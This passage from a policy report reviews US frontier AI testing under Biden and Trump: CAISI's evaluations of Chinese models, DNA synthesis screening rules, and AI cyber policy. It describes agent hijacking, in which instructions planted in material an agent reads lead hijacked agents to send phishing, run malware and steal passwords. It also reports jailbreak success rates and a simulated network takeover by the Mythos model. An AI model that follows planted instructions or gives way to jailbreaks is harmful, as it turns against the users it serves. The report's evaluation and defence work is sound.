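| Biological and chemical, classified | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | Agree a roadmap for future tests | 210 days |
| Biological and chemical, classified | Energy Department | Start a pilot project with facilities for such tests | 270 days |

Classified work on biology was the furthest behind because the agencies first had to plan it. Biden told them to consider how to keep other countries from mistaking a test for the development of offensive weapons. A simulation of how a model might help make a pathogen can resemble research on making one.

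Agencies had to send AISI their test results within 30 days, and AISI had to report to the president at least once a year. If any agency found that a model could be used to significantly harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer and pass on recommendations. Biden gave no agency the power to make the developer follow those recommendations. Companies took part voluntarily throughout, and the instruction to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation".

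On 20 November, AISI brought the agencies together in a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop tests and conduct red-teaming together. The o1 evaluation involved some of this cooperation. The NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, helped AISI with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with biology.

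Every deadline in the table fell after Trump took office, the earliest on 21 February 2025, so his appointees inherited the plan before most of the new capacity was due to be in place.

### A change of purpose in 2025

Trump's Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He called for AI systems free from ideological bias and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, but gave no instruction about testing models for dangerous abilities. He also ordered a review of everything done under Biden's 2023 order, including the memorandum NSM-25, which Biden had written to carry out one of that order's clauses. But Trump did not rescind the memorandum until June 2026, and the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on it.

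The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Press reports that month said NIST was preparing to dismiss probationary employees. The institute was barely a year old and had hired most of its staff recently, so the plan was a serious threat to it. No official count of the departures appears to be public, so it is hard to judge how much expertise the institute lost.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint fits AISI poorly, because the institute had issued guidance and signed voluntary agreements but had no power to regulate.

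The tasks listed below Lutnick's remarks are much closer to Biden's. CAISI would be industry's primary point of contact, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden had named those three and "system autonomy", the risk most closely related to loss of control. Lutnick's phrase "such as" would allow CAISI to test for autonomy too, but the word "demonstrable" suggests it might not, because loss of control is hard to test for.

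Biden had also wanted unclassified testing to address discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression where appropriate. CAISI's tasks include none of these. Lutnick instead told the centre to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and oppose other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, followed the same pattern. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed its introduction with David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. They described a race for global dominance and criticised Biden's order for foreshadowing "an onerous regulatory regime", but they also called for constant vigilance against misuse, theft and unforeseen risks. The plan kept the government's interest in what models say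 about politics, but with the opposite concern. It recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its voluntary AI risk management framework, and that the government buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

America's AI Action Plan called for the government to be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. It warned that the most powerful systems might soon create new dangers in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It argued for testing American models because they offer a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The plan recommended that CAISI evaluate the models in partnership with developers and expert agencies, and that federal agencies recruit leading AI researchers for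 this work. It addressed biosecurity separately.

This gave federal testing a justification that Trump's supporters could accept. An official who doubts that an American company would release anything dangerous can still want to know what a Chinese model will be able to do in a year. But the last recommendation came only five months after the reported plans to dismiss NIST's newest staff.

### Evaluations of Chinese models

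CAISI's most visible work after the renaming concerned China. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost an average of 35 percent less to run for similar performance.

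The security gaps were wider. In an agent-hijacking attack, someone plants malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. The same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

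That last comparison needs some caution, because a low figure for one technique does not mean that a model resists others. A year earlier, AISI had got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases with public jailbreaks. American developers may also have improved their defences in the meantime.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. Lutnick said the report showed "American AI dominates", though it also included evidence that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

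In December CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. It solved 40 percent of one set of cyber challenges, compared with 73.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. It agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese but 7 percent in English. Few people had adopted it. A month after release, it had a tenth as many downloads from the main model-sharing site as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age.

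CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, used a method from school examinations, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. CAISI estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from which tasks each model solved. The chance that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that each extra 200 points triples the odds of success.

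NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives V4 a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. By this measure, V4 is about eight months behind the frontier and level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures had placed it level with American models only two months old.

CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, which is good protection against choosing the ones that favour American companies. But a different, reasonable weighting of the results could give a shorter lag. CAISI gave each of its five subject areas equal weight. V4 nearly matched the leaders in mathematics and came within a few points of them in science, but it fell well behind on the only cyber benchmark (32 percent, against 71 for GPT-5.5) and the only abstract reasoning benchmark (46 against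 79). CAISI had also estimated V4's cyber score from part of the test.

CAISI found that V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, reversing its September finding on cost. Lutnick had used the September finding to argue for American superiority. CAISI published the new result anyway, which is some evidence that its staff could report unwelcome numbers.

These evaluations bear only partly on catastrophic risk. Cyber ability and weak safeguards are directly relevant, but party talking points and running costs concern influence and competition. None of the three published summaries reports testing whether the models could help with biological or chemical weapons. Such tests would matter especially for these models because their weights are public. CAISI may have run them and kept the results secret.

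### The 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover evaluation before and after release and allow testing in classified settings. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities. The federal government then had testing arrangements with five leading American developers, up from two under Biden.

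Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This helps testers, who can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them. TRAINS also survived, and officials from more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. CAISI also continued its joint work with the British institute, according to a list on NIST's website.

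CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. It did not name the models, report its findings or say how many evaluations took place before release, so the figure shows that CAISI was active but not whether its testing had any effect. Chris Fall, CAISI's newly appointed director, called independent measurement "essential" to understanding frontier AI. A month later, Trump's June order gave the NSA decisions that might otherwise have fallen to CAISI.

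### The order against state AI laws

The federal government could have kept its own testing voluntary and still left binding rules to the states. In September 2025, for example, California enacted a law that requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

The Action Plan recommended keeping federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, but not interfering with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. Trump went further in an order he signed on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the most onerous laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states that passed them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules.

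Trump's example of a bad law was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and he did not single out frontier safety. But his proposed exceptions covered matters such as child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI, not catastrophic risk. He also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and opponents could make the same constitutional argument against California's reporting rules. A president cannot repeal a state law, so California's would remain in force unless a court or Congress overturned it. Still, the order shows that the administration did not welcome state regulation as a substitute for the federal reporting duty it had ended.

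### Continuity, or a narrower programme

Observers disagreed about the renaming from the start. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed it as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao saw it as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness (*Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, 2025).

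For weapons and cyber testing, the evidence better supports the first reading. CAISI stayed in NIST, kept access to unreleased models and signed up more companies. Its short list of named risks is largely the same as AISI's. The administration could have ended this work by letting the agreements lapse, with almost no political consequences, but it renegotiated and extended them.

Carvao is more persuasive about the office's purpose. Biden's memorandum had already treated testing as a way to preserve American leadership, but Lutnick asked the same office to measure the dangers of American models, defend their makers against foreign regulation and secure American dominance of international standards. An evaluator with those duties has a reason to soften its public criticism of American companies, even if its staff are frank in private.

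The office's independence was limited under both presidents, since it always answered to the commerce secretary and relied on companies to hand over their models. Public scrutiny has declined more clearly. In 2024, outsiders could read that AISI had bypassed Sonnet's safeguards, and could compare Sonnet's scores with those of rival models. The May 2026 announcement gives no comparable detail about any American model. Secrecy is sometimes justified, particularly for classified tests and unreleased models, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether a developer has ever changed or delayed a model because of CAISI's findings.

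## Biological weapons risk: DNA synthesis screening and model controls

Government testers can measure a frontier model's knowledge of pathogens, but no federal rule requires the developer to act on the results. The Biden and Trump administrations both applied their firmest rule on biological weapons to purchases of synthetic DNA instead. Laboratories can order DNA by sending a supplier the genetic sequence as a computer file, and the supplier can check the order and the customer before mailing the physical molecule. In 2024, Biden's officials made such checks a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025, Trump told officials to revise or replace the scheme within 90 days. They issued the replacement in November 2026, 15 months late.

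### Two ways AI could add to the danger

General-purpose language models may reduce the expertise needed to make a biological weapon. Biological design tools, which are trained on data such as DNA and protein sequences, may let trained biologists do more than they could before. Companies can make their chatbots refuse dangerous questions, but researchers often publish design tools for anyone to download. Biden's reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models would have covered some of these tools, but it lapsed with his order.

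AI tools for biological design are improving quickly. In March 2025, a study requested by Biden's order and conducted by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that existing tools could design simple structures such as toxins but not a new virus. On 6 August 2026, Science published work from Stanford and the Arc Institute in which AI designed the genomes of 16 functioning viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and may lead to new treatments. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. After six rounds and more than 36,000 combinations of ingredients, the cost of making a test protein had fallen from $698 to $422 a gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

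### How much models help a novice

Early studies found that language models gave people little help with biological weapons tasks. In January 2024, RAND reported that teams planning a simulated biological attack produced plans of similar quality with and without a language model. The same month, OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students and found that a version of GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

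Models then became much better at answering questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions about laboratory work published in April 2025. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their specialities. But a person with a correct answer can still fail in the lab, because much laboratory skill comes from practice and is hard to write down.

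The best evidence on laboratory work is a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran between June and August 2025 and published in February 2026. The trial assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and frontier language models. Participants attempted five tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus from genetic material. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6 percent).

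So few people finished that this result is weak evidence about whether models helped. The individual tasks are more informative. The group with models did better on four of the five, and the largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent, narrowly missing the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models may therefore have hindered novices slightly or more than doubled their chances. The trial does show that the models of mid-2025 could not make most beginners competent at virology over a summer.

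The trial is much weaker evidence about the models available in late 2026. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, although a lack of manual skill would hold novices back however good the advice was. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. The trial also tested only beginners, so its results do not apply to a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step.

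### The safeguards developers chose

Developers had begun applying stronger biological safeguards before the trial's results were available. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under what it calls AI Safety Level 3, which includes filters that block dangerous biological answers and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require this level, though it had not established that it was. In a small trial where participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, those using the model scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet.

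In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. Both companies kept these levels of protection for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which they released in February 2026.

These decisions are consistent with the trial. The companies asked whether they could rule out a dangerous effect, which is a different test from whether the data demonstrate one, and the trial's range of plausible results is too wide to rule it out. However, Anthropic's own trial measured written plans, and a good plan is easier to produce than a virus.

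Each company acted under its own policy, which it could change. Refusals and filters also offer little protection once a model's weights are public. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats general-purpose models, biological data and biological AI tools as separate prevention problems, alongside DNA screening. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall had been Biden's homeland security adviser.

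### Why the government chose to regulate DNA purchases

Concern about synthetic DNA is older than concern about AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that scientists built poliovirus from chemically made genetic material in 2002, and that private companies and researchers then began working on ways to prevent misuse. Before synthesis, an attacker had to find a dangerous pathogen in nature or take it from a laboratory, where governments could guard the samples. Someone who can order the genetic material may not need a sample.

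An AI-generated design has to become a physical molecule before it can hurt anyone, and relatively few companies make such molecules to order. Screening their orders works whichever AI model the customer used, including a foreign model or one without safeguards. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that the cost falls mainly on DNA suppliers and hardly at all on AI developers. That probably helps explain why an administration opposed to burdens on AI companies was willing to keep and even strengthen the policy.

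### How a supplier screens an order

When a customer submits a sequence, software compares it with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. If either check raises a concern, staff look into the customer, the institution and the purpose of the order, then decide whether to fill, delay or refuse it. Suppliers may also report the order to the authorities.

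Officials have to decide the minimum sequence length the software should check, measured in nucleotides, the chemical letters of the genetic code. A shorter minimum catches smaller pieces of a dangerous genome but produces more false alarms. These usually arise because harmless organisms share stretches of DNA with their dangerous relatives. Chance matches are rare, since there are about 10^30 possible sequences of 50 nucleotides. Every false alarm takes up an expert's time and delays a legitimate experiment.

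The other decision is what to put in the database. The simplest method is to list the pathogens and toxins that the government already regulates and look for sequences that resemble theirs. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) argued that this was no longer enough, because a sequence from an unlisted organism can also cause harm when put into a new genetic setting. The department wanted suppliers to consider what a sequence does as well as where it comes from. This is the right aim, but it is hard to achieve because biologists do not know what every sequence does.

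AI makes a sequence's resemblance to known threats a less reliable guide to its danger. In October 2025, a study in Science showed that AI-redesigned versions of proteins could get past some screening software in computer tests, the Hindustan Times reported. The study did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and screening companies distributed fixes before it was published. The episode is an encouraging example of cooperation between researchers and suppliers, but it also means that suppliers need to keep updating their screening software.

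### What the 2023 order produced

The health department's guidance, which updated a 2010 version, was voluntary. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 seventeen days after the guidance was published. He gave his science office, OSTP, 180 days to write a screening framework and told agencies that fund life-sciences research to make following it a condition of funding. He also asked NIST to work with industry on technical standards and told the Homeland Security Department to arrange tests of how well screening worked.

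The Homeland Security Department had the same 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to create CBRN threats and to recommend ways to oversee the models involved. It completed its report on 26 April 2024 and published it that June. The department concluded that AI could lower barriers for attackers at every level of skill. It also warned that gaps in existing biological and chemical security rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes, deliberate or accidental, more likely. It mostly recommended shared guidelines and closer cooperation among government, companies and universities.

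Officials and outside experts made this assessment without running an experiment, and it did not settle how much existing models helped. Its point about gaps in the rules has held up better than any forecast about AI could, because anyone could verify at the time that no federal law required DNA suppliers to check their orders.

OSTP issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, the first working day after the deadline. The framework presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI while keeping its benefits for biology. Grantees could buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers attested to their own compliance.

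The president can attach conditions to research grants, but those conditions do not bind a company or hobbyist that receives no federal money. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* explains that the screening requirement applied to purchases made with federal life-sciences funding. A supplier that did not want those sales could ignore it.

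The framework initially covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, and officials planned to lower the minimum to 50 on 13 October 2026. From that date, suppliers would also have had to look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from a regulated organism. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that a group of federal agencies was to work out how to define these sequences before then.

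### Order 14292 and the missed deadline

Parts of the framework took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". The order dealt mainly with gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. It also required OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, by 3 August.

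Trump gave officials 180 days to prepare a strategy for biological research without federal funding, including proposals for legislation where existing powers fell short. In *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed this as a necessary step toward covering private buyers, and urged OSTP to approach Congress sooner and ask for clear authority over DNA synthesis, including the machines that perform it.

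On 23 July, eleven days before the deadline, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan's biosecurity section called for every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and for enforcement that did not depend on voluntary attestation. It also recommended that OSTP help suppliers share information about suspicious customers, so that someone refused by one company could not simply go to another. That September, Trump proposed using AI to help verify compliance with the international ban on biological weapons.

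But no new framework had appeared by the end of August. In September 2026, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) was still promising, in a website notice titled *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, to provide an update once the replacement was available.

The delay left suppliers unsure which rule applied. ChinaTalk wrote that the Trump administration had "nixed" Biden's framework, but on 2 October Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, treated the stricter 13 October requirements as still due to take effect and noted that officials had not issued the guidance suppliers needed to apply them. Trump's instruction to "revise or replace" the framework did not repeal it, which supports Ram's reading, but suppliers had little reason to invest in rules that the government had promised to rewrite.

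In July 2026, the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said it rested on refusing research that is too risky, monitoring risk across biomedical science, and holding researchers, institutions and funders accountable. The policy covers laboratory work, so it complements the checks on what scientists buy.

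### The November 2026 policy

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued memorandum NSTM-6, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit that wants Congress to make screening universal, gives the fullest account of the memorandum's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
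|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Recipients and subrecipients of that funding |
| Shortest sequence checked | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Proof that a supplier complies | The supplier's own attestation | Certification, with screening systems that NIST verifies |
| Benchtop machines | Sales covered, and makers told to build in screening | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline exceptions |
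| Suspicious orders | Suppliers asked to report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

The greatest change is in who checks suppliers' screening. Under the 2024 framework, a supplier could attest to good screening without anyone outside the company testing it. NIST will now set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and red-team suppliers and their software. Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years, which would help investigators trace an order after an attack.

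As written, Trump's policy is stricter than Biden's for federally funded buyers. A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise purchases.

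As of late 2026, the policy has replaced the 2024 framework but is not yet in full force. NTI says officials will phase it in by October 2027. Many of its safeguards still have to be built, and NIST must write the standards and verify screening systems before suppliers can rely on them. Until then, much of the protection will probably come from the voluntary screening that larger suppliers already do. Buyers without federal funding still have no federal duty to choose a supplier that screens, and suppliers have no general duty to screen.

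The timetable also depends on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarised Science's interviews with three biosecurity specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST had a lot to do quickly without certain funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to make misuse harder and to create a heavy workload for biosafety officers at research institutions.

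### Where screening fails

The largest gap is in screening orders from private buyers. According to NTI, the new policy states that agencies should implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but includes no means of enforcing this. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one with only private customers saves money by screening no one, and an attacker would have good reason to look for such a supplier.

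In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, an executive in the DNA synthesis industry, says that screening is expensive, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a company that skips it may win the business. Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to a common screening procedure, but he calls the arrangement largely an "honor system".

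Even a conscientious supplier sees only its own orders. Esvelt and Gammack both warn that someone might divide a dangerous design into parts that look harmless on their own. Suppliers could detect this more easily if they shared information about suspicious customers, as the Action Plan recommended, though they would have to protect customers' trade secrets.

Benchtop machines let a laboratory make DNA itself, so no supplier sees the sequence. The November policy addresses this by requiring machines to refuse unauthorised jobs, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rule covers only new machines. Many older ones are already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but does not require them to.

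If a domestic company refuses a private American customer, that customer could try a foreign one, and ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers. Imported synthetic DNA is hard to police at the border because a small vial of it looks like any other biological sample. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard procedures for identifying it.

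American rules might still influence sellers abroad. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that companies could adopt screening worldwide to keep access to the American market, without waiting for a treaty. This would work better if the rules covered every American buyer, because a foreign company can give up federally funded customers more easily than the whole American market.

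Gronvall also noted that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences, which would also help against natural epidemics. Her argument is a good reason not to rely on screening alone, but a weaker objection to screening itself, because closing the easiest route means an attacker needs more skill and time.

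*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. More than 80 percent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still be able to buy genetic material cheaply and easily. Meeting these targets would be a large improvement, but up to a fifth of suppliers could still fail to screen. Sentinel Bio proposes keeping attackers uncertain about which suppliers don't screen.

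### The case for a law

Only Congress can readily extend the duty to everyone, and support for that is unusually broad. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reported that on 3 June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the signatories included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach, and that screening is among the least restrictive precautions.

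The signatories have commercial reasons to agree. AI companies would bear almost none of the cost, and a law that made cheaper rivals screen would help established DNA suppliers. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, presents that competitive advantage as a benefit, while Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks. The security argument for screening does not depend on who profits, but capture is a real danger if Congress writes rules that only large suppliers can afford. Congress can reduce that danger by making good screening software available to small suppliers.

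Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have sponsored a bill that would require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and a Republican and a Democrat have introduced a narrower bill in the House. California legislators have considered a state requirement, but Gammack thinks buyers could evade it by ordering from another state. NTI wants Congress to combine the two federal bills and pass the combined bill early in the term that begins in January 2027. NTI's version would cover every supplier, reseller and machine maker selling to American or foreign customers, and would give the Commerce Department one year to issue binding rules.

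## Cyberattacks and critical infrastructure

Cyberattacks offer no checkpoint like the one in DNA synthesis, where a supplier can check an order before making a dangerous sequence. Someone who finds a software flaw with an AI model can exploit it over the internet at once. Much of federal policy has therefore dealt with protecting the targets. The Biden administration wrote voluntary guidance for the companies that run electricity, water, banking and other critical infrastructure. In 2025, the second Trump administration cut several of Biden's projects on AI for cyber defence. It then made cyber defence the centre of its frontier AI policy after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026.

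### Attack, defence and failure

Policy documents often treat three different problems as one: attackers' use of AI, defenders' use of AI, and failures of AI inside a system that relies on it. Such failures can happen without an attacker. For example, a utility's software may badly mispredict electricity demand, or an AI agent may make a payment its user never wanted.

A measure that helps with one problem can do nothing for another, or make it worse. For example, keeping a powerful model from the public hinders criminals, but it also hinders the people defending a small water company's systems, and it does not make the AI inside a bank more reliable.

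### Biden's guidance for infrastructure

Biden's 2023 order required the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess, within 90 days and every year after that, how AI might make their sector more vulnerable to failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. Nine agencies had sent assessments to the Homeland Security Department by late January 2024. The order also required the Treasury to advise banks. In March 2024, the Treasury warned that small institutions were falling behind large ones, which had more data and expertise for building AI defences.

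The Department of Homeland Security published AI guidelines for infrastructure operators on 29 April 2024. It divided the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the way people design or deploy AI. The guidelines advised operators to record where they used AI, measure the risks and deal with the most serious ones. Biden's executive order gave officials 240 days after the guidelines to take steps toward making at least part of this advice compulsory. That period ended in late December 2024, and no general mandate appears to have followed.

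In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a framework that divided responsibility among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Cloud providers would guard data centres and watch for suspicious activity, developers would test models for dangerous capabilities, and operators would monitor how AI performed in their own systems. An advisory board that included the heads of several frontier companies helped write it. The framework addressed a practical problem, since a water company cannot inspect how a model it rents was trained, and the developer does not know which pumps the model controls. But the framework was voluntary, and in January 2025, under Trump, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees.

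Biden handled defence separately, through a trial in which agencies used AI to look for flaws in government software. The results were modest. CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, reported in July 2024 that analysts needed a lot of time to learn some of the tools and that the benefit could be negligible.

### The two cyber orders of 2025

On 16 January 2025, four days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144 on cybersecurity. Its section on AI was almost entirely about defence. Trump amended the order on 6 June with Executive Order 14306, which removed most of the AI section.

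| Biden's order 14144 | After Trump's order 14306 |
|---|---|
| Pilot project on AI defence of energy infrastructure | Cut |
| Defense Department programme to use advanced models for cyber defence | Cut |
| Funding for new research datasets, and wider access to existing ones | Only wider access kept |
| Research on secure AI systems, AI-written code and incidents involving AI | Cut |
| Tracking of flaws in AI software through agencies' normal procedures | Kept, with a new deadline |

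The White House said it was refocusing the work on vulnerabilities "rather than censorship", but none of the deleted items concerned speech. Trump also dropped a requirement that software suppliers send the government machine-readable proof of secure development practices. Agencies could still pursue similar projects under other powers, but they no longer had instructions to do so or deadlines to meet.

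The July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, in which companies and agencies would exchange warnings about AI-related threats. Homeland Security would lead it with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the president's cyber policy staff. Banks, power companies and other sectors already had centres of this kind. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy considers the vulnerability clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June 2026 closely related to this proposal, though the two would share different information. A clearinghouse also has to check reported flaws and get someone to fix them.

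### Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to selected technology companies, a large bank and organisations that maintain widely used software, so they could repair their products before attackers had a comparable model.

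The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, independently tested Mythos on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack took 32 steps, from looking for a way in to taking full control. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Finishing so many steps is still demanding, because if the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need about a 96 percent chance of success at each one to finish all 32 three times in ten.

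The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and the institute cautioned that it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. The test is therefore weaker evidence about the risk to a large bank with a round-the-clock security team than about the risk to rural hospitals or town water utilities, which may have no one monitoring their networks.

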